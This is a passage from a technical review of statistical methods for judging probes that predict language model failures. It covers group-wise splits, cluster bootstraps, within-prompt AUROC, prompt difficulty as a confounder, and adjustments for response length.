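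The other probe read one reply at a time. For about 74% of its test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same conversation, with the opposite label, so the probe tended to give the wrong label and scored 21.75%. Kirin had taken this low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison, but has since withdrawn that evidence. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a similar case, in which accuracy at one layer was 0.244 with a leaky split and 0.56 without the leak.

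### Remedies and their costs

Group-wise cross-validation prevents these leaks by keeping every row from a group in the same part of the split, but the researcher has to choose the group. Splitting by response keeps each response's tokens together but can still put attempts at the same prompt on both sides, and splitting by prompt would not have kept Tong and colleagues' questions about the same person together. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) argues that the choice depends on where the classifier will be used. A probe may legitimately learn the peculiarities of 200 prompts if a company will only ever run those prompts, but if new prompts will arrive, the test prompts must be new as well.

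The split also needs checking, since faulty identifiers can let items cross it. In Kirin (2026), *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, 195 mathematics items crossed the split because their identifiers collided. Without them, a probe that picks the best of several answers scored 0.627 instead of 0.669.

Group-wise cross-validation usually lowers the score, but it doesn't make the training data less repetitive. Bogdan points out that a probe can still learn the quirks of individual responses, so adding more tokens from the same responses may make the probe worse. Group-wise cross-validation also doesn't correct the error bars, which need a separate correction.

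The cluster bootstrap is the most flexible correction because it works for AUROC and almost any other statistic. In the example with 200 prompts, the researcher draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, takes all 25 attempts for each, and recomputes the AUROC. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Wang resamples documents this way, and Kirin resamples questions. Unless the researcher retrains the probe each time, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of training prompts.

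The method is less reliable with few groups. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each person raised this to 94.7%, but made the intervals too wide when each person had only about three texts.

Clustered standard errors need no resampling. Social scientists developed them, and Miller brought them to language model evaluation. For an average score s̄ over n answers,

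SE² = SE²_independent + (1/n²) Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements this for repeated samples of one question, and standard regression software does the same for slopes. These standard errors are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups, and most comparisons across models have far fewer.

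A mixed-effects model estimates the dependence as part of the analysis. For failure, it could take the form

log-odds of failure = α + β(x − x̄_g) + γx̄_g + u_g

Here x is an attempt's metric, x̄_g is the average metric for its prompt, and u_g is the prompt's own tendency to produce failures, modeled as a draw from a normal distribution. β describes the association within prompts, and γ describes the association between prompts. Using x as the only metric term would blend the two associations into one coefficient.

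This separation is useful, but it relies on more assumptions. The formula gives every prompt the same β. If the association differs between prompts, the interval for β will be too narrow unless the model allows for that variation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a standard mixed model uses one variance for all groups, even when some are much more repetitive than others, and suggests comparing the model's results with Miller's standard errors. Bogdan considers such models the most technically correct choice but advises interpretability researchers against them, because most of their readers will not know the method.

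Bogdan prefers to reduce each group to one number. He and his colleagues studied how sentences in a model's reasoning affect one another. They had two matrices for each of 20 responses and wanted to know whether the two were correlated. Each matrix had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements, so pooling them would have given more than 100,000 data points and a tiny p-value.

Bogdan explains the danger with a hypothetical in which 11 responses show a positive relation and 9 a negative one. Pooling would treat this as roughly 110,000 points against 90,000, which looks decisive, but 20 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads 41% of the time. The researchers instead computed one correlation per response, averaged the 20 values, and reported that 18 were positive. Twenty coin tosses produce 18 or more heads about once in 5,000 tries.

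Analysts can apply the same approach to failures by computing an AUROC within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. This reduces the sample size, because a prompt contributes only if some of its attempts fail and others succeed. Most of Miglani and colleagues' problems did not meet this condition.

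## Prompt difficulty as a common cause

Averaging AUROC within prompts also controls for prompt difficulty. A hard prompt raises the chance of failure and also changes the activations, which reflect the topic, length and type of problem. A probe can therefore learn to predict failure by recognising hard prompts, with no information about how a particular attempt is going. Difficulty is then a common cause of the metric and the failure, much as age is a common cause of grey hair and heart disease.

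A model's activations contain a lot of information about prompt difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes on activations from before the model began its answer to predict the difficulty of problems from a mathematics competition for school students. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty scores estimated from the students' results.

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting only how difficult a prompt is. Suppose half of the prompts fail 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, and a probe detects only which half a prompt belongs to. Then 85% of failures come from the hard half and 85% of successes come from the easy half. If we pair a random failure with a random success, the probe ranks them correctly 72% of the time and ties 26% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.85.

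### Splitting the AUROC

Some of the pairs behind a pooled AUROC share a prompt and the rest do not, so the pooled figure is a weighted average of the two groups. Bulut uses this to separate the two kinds of information:

AUROC_pooled = L · AUROC_within + (1 − L) · AUROC_between

L is the share of pairs in which both attempts answer the same prompt.

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula and give a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one right on the second. A certainty score is 1 for every answer to the first question and 0 for every answer to the second. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 18 of these pairs, both answers are to the same question, so their scores tie. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, even though the score cannot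 help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

L becomes very small as the number of prompts grows. With 100 prompts, eight attempts per prompt and four failures per prompt, only 1% of the pairs share a prompt, so L = 0.01, as in the earlier example with ten attempts. If a better probe raises the within-prompt AUROC from 0.5 to 0.9, the pooled AUROC rises by 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, which almost no study could detect.

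When every prompt has the same number of attempts, L has a simple form:

L = (share of the variance in failure that lies within prompts) / (number of prompts)

Sampling 256 attempts per prompt instead of eight makes the within-prompt AUROC much more precise, but it does not make the pooled AUROC any more sensitive to how well the metric separates failures from successes within a prompt.

A predictor that uses only the prompt gives every attempt at that prompt the same score. All within-prompt pairs are therefore tied, and the predictor's within-prompt AUROC is exactly 0.5, however well it measures difficulty. If a metric's within-prompt AUROC reliably differs from 0.5, the metric must reflect something that differs between attempts.

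The formula weights each prompt's AUROC by its number of pairs, so prompts with a failure rate near 50% count most, but researchers can also weight all prompts equally. Zhou and colleagues' best-performing certainty score, which measures the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth, had a within-question AUROC of 0.583 when weighted by pairs and 0.615 when every question counted equally. Across their 660,480 responses, 99% of the pairs combined responses to different questions, so the pooled AUROC (0.799) was close to the AUROC for those pairs (0.801).

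### An early signal and its reconstruction

The result that Bulut reconstructed comes from David (2025), *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David tested Qwen3-8B on 1,500 problems from the MATH benchmark, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. The model answered each problem once, always taking the most likely next token. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. Token entropy and response length together reached 0.59 after eight tokens. David concluded that models assess their own chances of success almost as soon as they start reasoning.

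The activations at the first four tokens draw on the whole prompt, so they can reflect its difficulty. With one attempt per problem, L is 0, and difficulty alone could produce the score. David also left out the middle difficulty level, which made the differences in difficulty large. Qwen solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 82% of its failures therefore came from the hard group and 73% of its successes from the easy group, so a predictor based only on the group would have an AUROC of 0.77.

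David's probe still scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it detected more than whether a problem was in the easy or hard group. But each group contained 750 problems from two levels, so differences in difficulty within each group could still have affected these scores. David did recognise the effect of difficulty at later points in the responses, where the probe's scores declined because the responses to easy problems had finished and only those to hard problems remained.

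For the reconstruction, Bulut used public data that included 256 attempts by another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut ran the saved responses through a compressed copy of the model to record its activations, then trained a probe of the same design. On eight attempts per problem, the pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 (95% interval 0.735 to 0.919), very close to David's result.

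For the within-problem test, Bulut used all 256 attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The same probe scored 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) after four tokens, and none of its scores at the nine later positions tested, up to token 512, differed detectably from chance. This is the strongest part of Bulut's evidence because the narrow interval rules out all but a small average signal for this probe, although the upper limit rises to 0.562 if problems are weighted by their number of pairs.

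The reconstruction does not match David's result at later tokens. Bulut's pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and to about 0.55 after 32, while David's probe stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt fading as the model writes. The difference may also arise because Bulut's probe was trained on far fewer problems, 22 of which accounted for 94% of the failures. Whatever the cause, the reconstruction provides little evidence about what David's probe detected after the first few tokens.

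### How high difficulty alone can score

Bulut also scored each attempt by the share of *other* attempts at the same problem that succeeded, using nothing from the attempt itself. On 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, this predictor's AUROC was 0.873 (0.870 to 0.876), even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 science questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered 256 times each, it was 0.917.

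In the reconstruction's data, the success rate of other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.981, compared with the probe's 0.849. Bulut cites published reasoning probes with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty alone can reach that range. This doesn't prove that those probes detect difficulty. The success rate is also much better information than a probe is likely to extract from a prompt, because it comes from running the model on the problem and checking its answers.

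Within a prompt, this predictor always favours failed attempts over successful ones. If two of four attempts succeed, each successful attempt has one success among the other three, while each failed attempt has two. The predictor's within-prompt AUROC is therefore 0 by construction. A probe that scores 0.5 within prompts is only at chance, so its higher score is not a useful improvement over the predictor.

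### Comparing a metric with the prompt

When there is only one attempt per prompt, researchers can still compare the metric with a prompt-only baseline, a predictor that uses the prompt but nothing from the attempt or the model's internals. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested their word-based and length-based baselines on single yes-or-no outcomes. These are the AUROCs for five of their settings:

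| Model and task | Probe | Question's words | Question's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with long reasoning, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

(Success means a correct single answer in the first two rows, a correct majority vote among five answers in the third, and at least one correct program out of five in the last two.)

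The highest score in the table, 0.91, is only 0.05 above the score obtained using the question's words alone. The 0.84 in the first row is better evidence that activations add information, because using the words alone gives only 0.64 there. In two of the five rows, a baseline scores higher than the probe.

Any metric looks better against a weak baseline, and human ratings of difficulty are a weak baseline because models and people find different problems hard. When Lugoloobi and colleagues let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, the correlation between their probe's predictions of difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. A metric can therefore beat human ratings by tracking which prompts are hard for this particular model, even if it contains no information about the individual attempt.

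For a claim about the model's attempt, a stricter test is to compare the metric with a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Unlike a prompt-only baseline, this probe uses the model's internals, and it captures more of what makes the prompt hard for that model.

Another option is to compare only attempts at prompts with the same difficulty score. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for the confidence that models state in words, and reports an average AUROC of 0.74 across 36 combinations of model and benchmark. This method controls for difficulty only as well as the score measures it, because two prompts with the same score can still differ in how hard they are.

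Bulut preregistered a test with a prompt-only baseline, fixing the analysis before evaluating the held-out problems. Two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, each attempted 89 MATH problems, 17 of which Bulut held out for the final test. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple statistics of the problem's text and which model was answering. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, including entropy and how far the activations moved from token to token.

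The AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.853, a gain of 0.026 before rounding (95% interval −0.054 to +0.167). In a second test, which predicted whether fresh attempts limited to 4,096 tokens would usually solve the problem, the AUROC fell by 0.090 (interval −0.213 to +0.033).

The first test is weak evidence that early signals add nothing. An AUROC of 0.828 can rise by at most 0.172, so the interval extends almost to the largest possible gain. For Gemma, the baseline already separated successes from failures perfectly, so improvement was possible only on 17 attempts by Ministral, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. Bulut also set no equivalence margin, the largest gain that would count as negligible. Without one, failing to find a gain does not show that there is none.

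Bulut's evidence about activations also comes only from small models and mathematics problems. The results on science questions show only that difficulty can produce a high AUROC there too. Activations in larger models, or in models working on other tasks, might carry more information about how an attempt is going.

### Signals that remain within a prompt

Bulut's within-problem result may instead reflect how the probe was trained. A probe trained on many problems at once will mostly learn difficulty, because difficulty best separates its training examples, and it may miss a weaker signal about the attempt. After seeing the main results, Bulut tested this by subtracting each problem's average activations before training a new probe. The new probe was still at chance after four tokens (0.490). It reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, with an interval from 0.522 to 0.588, and stayed between 0.52 and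 0.54 after that.

Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. Three probes scored between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens, but their problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. The lowest score is barely above 0.76, the highest that any problem reached when Bulut shuffled the labels. In the other two problems, failed responses were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first, and the activations contained an early sign of this.

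Kirin found a larger early signal in Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. The model answered each synthetic logic question four times, and Kirin kept the answers that stated no conclusion in their first 48 tokens. On a first set of 599 questions, a probe on the activations from those tokens predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

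Difficulty explained much of that gap. Prompt length and the number of proof steps reached 0.686 without any activations. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the token probabilities. This baseline scored 0.681, and the activations scored 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (interval −0.006 to 0.109). In a stricter comparison, Kirin also included the activations at the end of the prompt in the baseline, and the gain was 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089).

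The within-question test gave clearer evidence. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, so difficulty cannot explain why the probe scored one higher than the other. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of Kirin's 73 held-out pairs (64% to 83%) and in 71% of all 237 pairs in the data.

The signal may come from rushed answers, as in two of Bulut's problems. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the other 52 pairs. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the first 48 tokens ranked 75% of the held-out pairs correctly, so the activations may contain no information beyond what is in the text.

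The result has also not replicated elsewhere so far. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin's probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (45% to 61%). For a closely related model on the same logic questions, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance, but the second also includes effects almost as large as the original.

Within-prompt signals are easier to find once an attempt is nearly over. Zhou and colleagues' certainty score was close to chance when computed from the opening tokens, but its average within-question AUROC was 0.633 when computed from only the final answer's tokens. Miglani and colleagues tested probes on finished programs from six diffusion models and found within-problem AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. To check that the probes did not just recognise sloppy code, they made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with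 "<=", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed. The AUROC was 0.67 on 392 altered programs. These signals can help choose among finished attempts, but they come too late to stop a bad attempt early.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, offer a good design for such tests, although they measured text rather than activations. They collected 16 responses per question from ten models, subtracted each question's average from both the metric and correctness, and correlated the differences. They also fitted a mixed-effects model as a check. The share of reasoning steps in abandoned approaches correlated with failure in all ten models, on both mathematics and science questions.

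Every within-prompt analysis has to drop the questions that a model always or never answered correctly, so its result describes only the remaining questions. Zhou and colleagues had to drop about a third of their combinations of model and question. The chance that average certainty ranked two questions in the order of the model's success rates was 0.740 on all combinations, but 0.666 on those that remained. Comparing the 0.740 with a within-question score of 0.615 therefore exaggerates the difference, because the two figures describe different sets of questions.

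### When to leave difficulty in

A signal that detects only difficulty is still useful for decisions about prompts. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router, a system that chooses which model should answer each question. For every model in a pool, a probe estimates the chance of success from activations before the answer begins, and the router picks the model with the highest value of

estimated chance of success − λ × expected cost

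where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. The pool contained two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest setting at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2025 competition, it matched the strongest setting's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. They varied λ and reported the points where the router matched the strongest model, so someone who has to fix λ in advance may save less.

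The router chooses before any attempt exists, so its probes would have a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is not a flaw in them. Zhou and colleagues' system for deciding how many answers to sample also relies on a difficulty signal. With the same voting method, it used far fewer tokens and lost at most 0.33 percentage points of accuracy.

Sometimes the failure label is a property of the prompt. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, predicted whether a model that solves a problem will still get it right after someone rewords it or adds a contradictory premise. Whenever two of their models had labels for the same competition problem, the labels agreed. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict how long a reference model would reason about a problem, and classified problems with short predicted reasoning as robust. This classification was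 correct in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on the problem's length.

However, the relation between difficulty and failure can change from one set of prompts to another. The AUROC of the same difficulty signal was 0.88 on the competition problems and 0.35 on problems from MATH, where the easier problems were less robust. Ishraq and colleagues trace most of the reversal to one kind of rewrite, which often made the models fail and was applied mainly to easy problems in the MATH data. A router or monitor that relies on difficulty needs testing on the prompts it will receive.

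Adjusting for difficulty can also remove a real internal cause of failure. Suppose a model fails every attempt at a question because it never learned the relevant fact, and a metric that detects the missing fact has the same value each time. A within-prompt analysis drops this question because the outcome never varies, and adjusting for the model's failure rate on each prompt leaves no difference in failure for the metric to predict. If the claim is about why some prompts are hard for a model, the differences between prompts are the effect under study. A better check is whether the metric predicts failure on new prompts better than a strong prompt-only baseline.

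Most failures may be of this kind. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) restarted two Qwen3 models from several points in each failed response and counted how often they reached the right answer. The most common failures were on problems the model almost never solved, even when restarted from the beginning. Fewer than half of the failed responses had a success rate above 10% from that starting point. A within-prompt test with a few attempts per problem would leave out most of the others.

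Subhnil and colleagues studied which failures a correctness probe misses. Some failed responses could still have succeeded from every point the researchers tested, while others became hopeless after one step. Both kinds begin with a reasonable chance of success, so the researchers could adjust for that chance, along with response length, the position of the answer and the problem's difficulty rating. After the adjustment, the probe was still more likely to miss the second kind, by 12.5 percentage points on the larger model and 3.7 on the smaller one. The researchers could not make the same adjustment for failures on problems beyond the model's ability. These are defined by a low initial chance of success, and no failures of the other kinds start with a chance that low, so there is nothing to compare them with.

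## Length, wording and the limits of statistical adjustment

Factors other than difficulty can also link an internal metric to failure, so Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for response length and answer position as well as difficulty. Some of these factors are visible in the text, such as response length, the words a question uses, or whether it asks about a recent event. Many researchers add such factors to a regression, but this can leave much of their influence in place and can also remove a real effect.

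A factor can create a false association only if it is related to both the metric and the failures. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. But the uncertainty scores tested showed no recurring dependence on length, so length is unlikely to explain how well they work.

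### How response length enters a metric

Many metrics change with length by arithmetic alone. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses in which a model repeats itself in a loop until it reaches the limit of 4,096 tokens. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models (Apertus, Llama and Mistral). Their monitors score every token, and a response's score is its highest token score. Even random scores then have an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to contain a high score. If one response has N tokens and another has M, the highest of their random scores falls in the first with probability N/(N + M). For a loop of 4,096 tokens and a normal response of 455, that probability is 0.90.

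Geometric metrics can also depend on response length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* examines directness, which is the net displacement of a response's activations divided by the length of their path. In a random walk of N equal steps, path length grows in proportion to N but displacement grows only in proportion to √N, so directness falls roughly as 1/√N. It is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Directness also falls as a language model's responses get longer, although the model's activations do not follow a random walk.

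The study measured directness in six reasoning models on 500 competitive programming problems from Codeforces, with five attempts per problem. It compared directness with a difficulty score based on how often 32 models solved each problem. The median rank correlation was −0.73, which suggests that models wander more on hard problems. The researchers then fitted a regression of directness on the logarithm of response length for each model, and correlated the residuals (the part of directness that length did not predict) with difficulty. The median correlation became +0.41, so responses to harder problems tended to be more direct for their length.

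Models without reasoning training had a corrected median of −0.04 on the same problems. The corrected medians for both groups were close to zero on mathematics and about +0.25 on logic puzzles. Length also affected the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of a path's variance, a metric close to one that Masoomi and colleagues used. In the reasoning models on Codeforces, the correlation between this number and difficulty fell from 0.65 to 0.18 after the correction.

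A metric can depend on response length even when its name suggests something else. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's responses to mathematics problems. Long responses contain more of most words, including these, and the count's AUROC for predicting correctness fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a regression removed the effect of length.

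How well length predicts failure depends on the task. Across Althoubi's eight models, length alone had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A metric that easily beats length on multiple-choice questions may therefore add no predictive information beyond length on open-ended mathematics.

### Wording and dates

The wording of a question can indicate whether a model is likely to fail before the model has written anything. Models often fail on questions about events that happened after their training data ends, and such questions usually mention a year. A probe that appears to detect whether a model knows the answer may only be detecting the year mentioned in the question.

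In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built a set of 784 questions to separate the two. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62% of the questions about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 19% of those about later events, and 33% of the 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff.

Based on the published counts, a rule that predicts a correct answer to every pre-cutoff question has an AUROC of 0.68 without the obscure questions and still has 0.66 with them. Including the obscure questions therefore does not remove the influence of the date from a pooled score, but it does bring the number of pre-cutoff failures to 156, enough to test a probe on pre-cutoff questions alone.

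Kazei also compared the probe, which read the activations at the end of the prompt, with four prompt-only baselines. These used the question's words, simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned, its subject area, and finally the category that the question's writer had assigned. This table shows accuracy against the strongest baseline in each case:

| What the probe predicts | Questions | Baseline | Probe | Gain (points) |
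|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | all 784 | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct answer | 296 before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct answer | 153 obscure | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal instead of wrong answer | 549 refused or wrong | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal instead of wrong answer | 393 of these, after the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On the full set, the probe is 12.4 points more accurate than always guessing "wrong", which is right 70.0% of the time. Baselines that don't use activations achieve most of that gain. The probe beats the strongest baseline by 2.4 points, a conservative estimate because that baseline includes the writer's category, which is a rough difficulty label. The probe beats simple text features alone by 5.1 points. The accuracy of the correctness probes varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so none of their gains is clear evidence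 of extra information.

The gains for refusals are about four times the variation between folds. Every refusal was to a post-cutoff question. The last row is therefore the fairest test, because the date cannot separate refusals from wrong answers there. So the activations contain information about whether the model will refuse, which these baselines could not extract from the question.

The result for correctness does not hold for every model. On two other sets of factual questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei notes that the baselines are hand-made and that a better text classifier could probably beat them, which would reduce all of these gains.

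### Controls that measure the wrong thing slightly

Controlling for a variable removes only what that variable measures. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it feels reduces it only to 0.33, because the ratings are a noisy measure of temperature. This leftover association is called residual confounding. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false association remained statistically significant 92% of the time.

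Software can count tokens exactly, so a response's length has no measurement error. But length is often a stand-in for something else, such as how much work a problem takes, and it measures that imprecisely because some responses are long for other reasons. The correlation between a metric x and failure y after controlling for z is

r_partial = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose the work a problem takes correlates 0.7 with both the metric and the failure rate, and fully explains why the two are related. They then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Length measures the work with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of its variance reflects real differences in work. Its correlations with the metric and the failure rate are therefore 0.7 × √0.8 = 0.63. Controlling for length gives

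(0.49 − 0.392) / (1 − 0.392) = 0.16

when the right answer is 0. With a reliability of 0.4, the result is 0.37.

A larger sample makes the false conclusion more likely. With 100 prompts, a partial correlation of 0.16 has a p-value of about 0.11, and most researchers would not claim a relation. With 500 prompts, the same correlation has a p-value of about 0.0003. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% has an actual rate of 25%. At a reliability of 0.4, the actual rate is 76%.

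Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error. If there are several measures of the same factor, the researcher can estimate reliability from the data. If there is only one, the researcher has to assume a value, and they advise trying a range. In the example above, assuming the true reliability of 0.8 brings the partial correlation to 0, but assuming 0.9 leaves it at 0.10.

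### The shape of the adjustment

Regression also requires assuming a shape for the relation between length and the metric. If the true relation is curved but the regression fits a straight line, some of the effect of length stays in the residuals.

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* tests four forms of its correction for response length. The coefficients from using the logarithm of length had a rank correlation of 0.96 with those from using 1/√length, but −0.003 with the results of a regression that took logarithms of both variables and −0.62 with the results of comparing responses within length bins. The gap between reasoning and ordinary models remained under all four corrections, though its size varied.

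The partial correlation formula helps explain why the results are so unstable. The study removed length from directness but not from difficulty, so the formula's denominator is only √(1 − r_xz²), where r_xz is the correlation between directness and length. With a raw correlation of −0.73, if length correlates −0.97 with directness and 0.85 with difficulty, the corrected value is (−0.73 + 0.82)/0.24 = 0.39, close to the published +0.41. If another form of length correlated −0.85 with directness, the corrected value would be −0.01. When length explains nearly all of a metric, the result depends on a small difference between two large numbers. The −0.73 is therefore poor evidence that models wander on hard problems, but the exact value of +0.41 is not reliable either.

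Dividing by length, another common correction, can give a different result from regression. When Althoubi divided the count of hedging words by response length, the AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.611, compared with 0.474 after regression.

Curvature matters less when the factor is a weak predictor in any form. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests. Removing prompt length from the activations with a linear regression lowered this to 0.842. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and none of the nonlinear models tried improved on that. Leftover effects of prompt length therefore cannot account for most of the 0.842, although the topic or wording of the prompt still might.

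### Comparing responses of similar length

Matching avoids assuming a curve by comparing only responses of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, sorted responses into ten bins by length, computed an AUROC within each bin and averaged the results. They tested thirteen uncertainty scores on three models and four benchmarks, including a new score of their own, U-Lens, which combines mean token entropy with a reading of the activations. TokUR measures uncertainty by making small random changes to the model's weights. Here are five of the scores:

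| Score | AUROC, all responses | AUROC within length bins |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TokUR | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | 0.71 | 0.69 |

TokUR looks better than mean entropy before responses are matched on length, but clearly worse afterwards. Matching also lowers the score of maximum entropy more than that of mean entropy, which is expected if longer responses have more chances to contain a high value. However, Braun and colleagues sampled one response per question in each run, so question difficulty could still explain the scores that remain after matching.

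Matching leaves some variation in length within each bin. If lengths follow a normal distribution, ten equal bins leave about 4% of their variance within the bins, and four leave about 14%. *UMAS* (2026), which scores the uncertainty of systems made of several language models, uses four bins. Length alone still had an AUROC of 0.56 within them, down from 0.66. The new score's lead over the best alternative narrowed from 12.0 to 8.2 points, and some of that lead could still come from length. More bins would reduce the remaining variation but leave fewer failures and successes to compare in each.

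A stronger method is to hold the factor fixed by design. Braun and colleagues also describe an experiment that keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the length of the reasoning, by inserting irrelevant filler. If a score changes, the inserted text must be the cause. But a model would not normally write such filler, so the score may change because the text is strange rather than because it is longer. Miglani and colleagues used altered programs that differed from the originals by as little as one operator, which kept both length and wording almost constant while allowing the outcome to change.

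*Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* warns that researchers often write "we controlled for" a factor and conclude that it no longer biases their result, when their method did not remove the bias. When a study adjusts for length, readers need to know at least whether it used a regression or bins, what curve or bin width it assumed, and how well length still predicts failure after the adjustment.

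### When length is a consequence of failure

All of these methods assume that length comes before the failure, but in De Negri and colleagues' data it comes after, because a model that enters a loop keeps writing until it reaches the 4,096-token limit. A rule that flags a response only when it hits that limit had an AUROC of 0.9988 to 0.9995 on the three models. The rule is useless as a warning because it flags the response only after the whole loop has been written.

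Matching on length would not help here. Only about 0.2% of Apertus's normal responses reached the length limit, fewer than ten in the main test set, so there are almost no normal responses of equal length to compare with its 116 loops.

Where the lengths do overlap, adjusting for a consequence of failure can hide a real signal. Suppose a metric detects confusion that makes attempts fail, and failing attempts run longer because the model keeps trying. If the metric correlates 0.5 with failure and failure correlates 0.8 with length, then the metric correlates 0.4 with length. Controlling for length reduces the metric's correlation with failure from 0.5 to 0.33, even though length did not contribute to that correlation.

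The same three correlations could arise if length were a common cause of the metric and the failures, and then 0.33 would be the better estimate. The regression output is identical in both cases, so choosing between the figures requires knowing how the responses came about.

Adjustment can also create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose uncertainty and failure are unrelated, but each makes responses longer and correlates 0.5 with length. Among responses of the same length, those with less uncertainty will then tend to have failed more often, and the partial correlation between uncertainty and failure is −0.25/0.75 = −0.33. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* makes this point about studies of how well people judge their own performance, where researchers often equalise performance between conditions. It argues that controlling for a variable just because it correlates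 with the effect of interest may introduce bias as easily as remove it.

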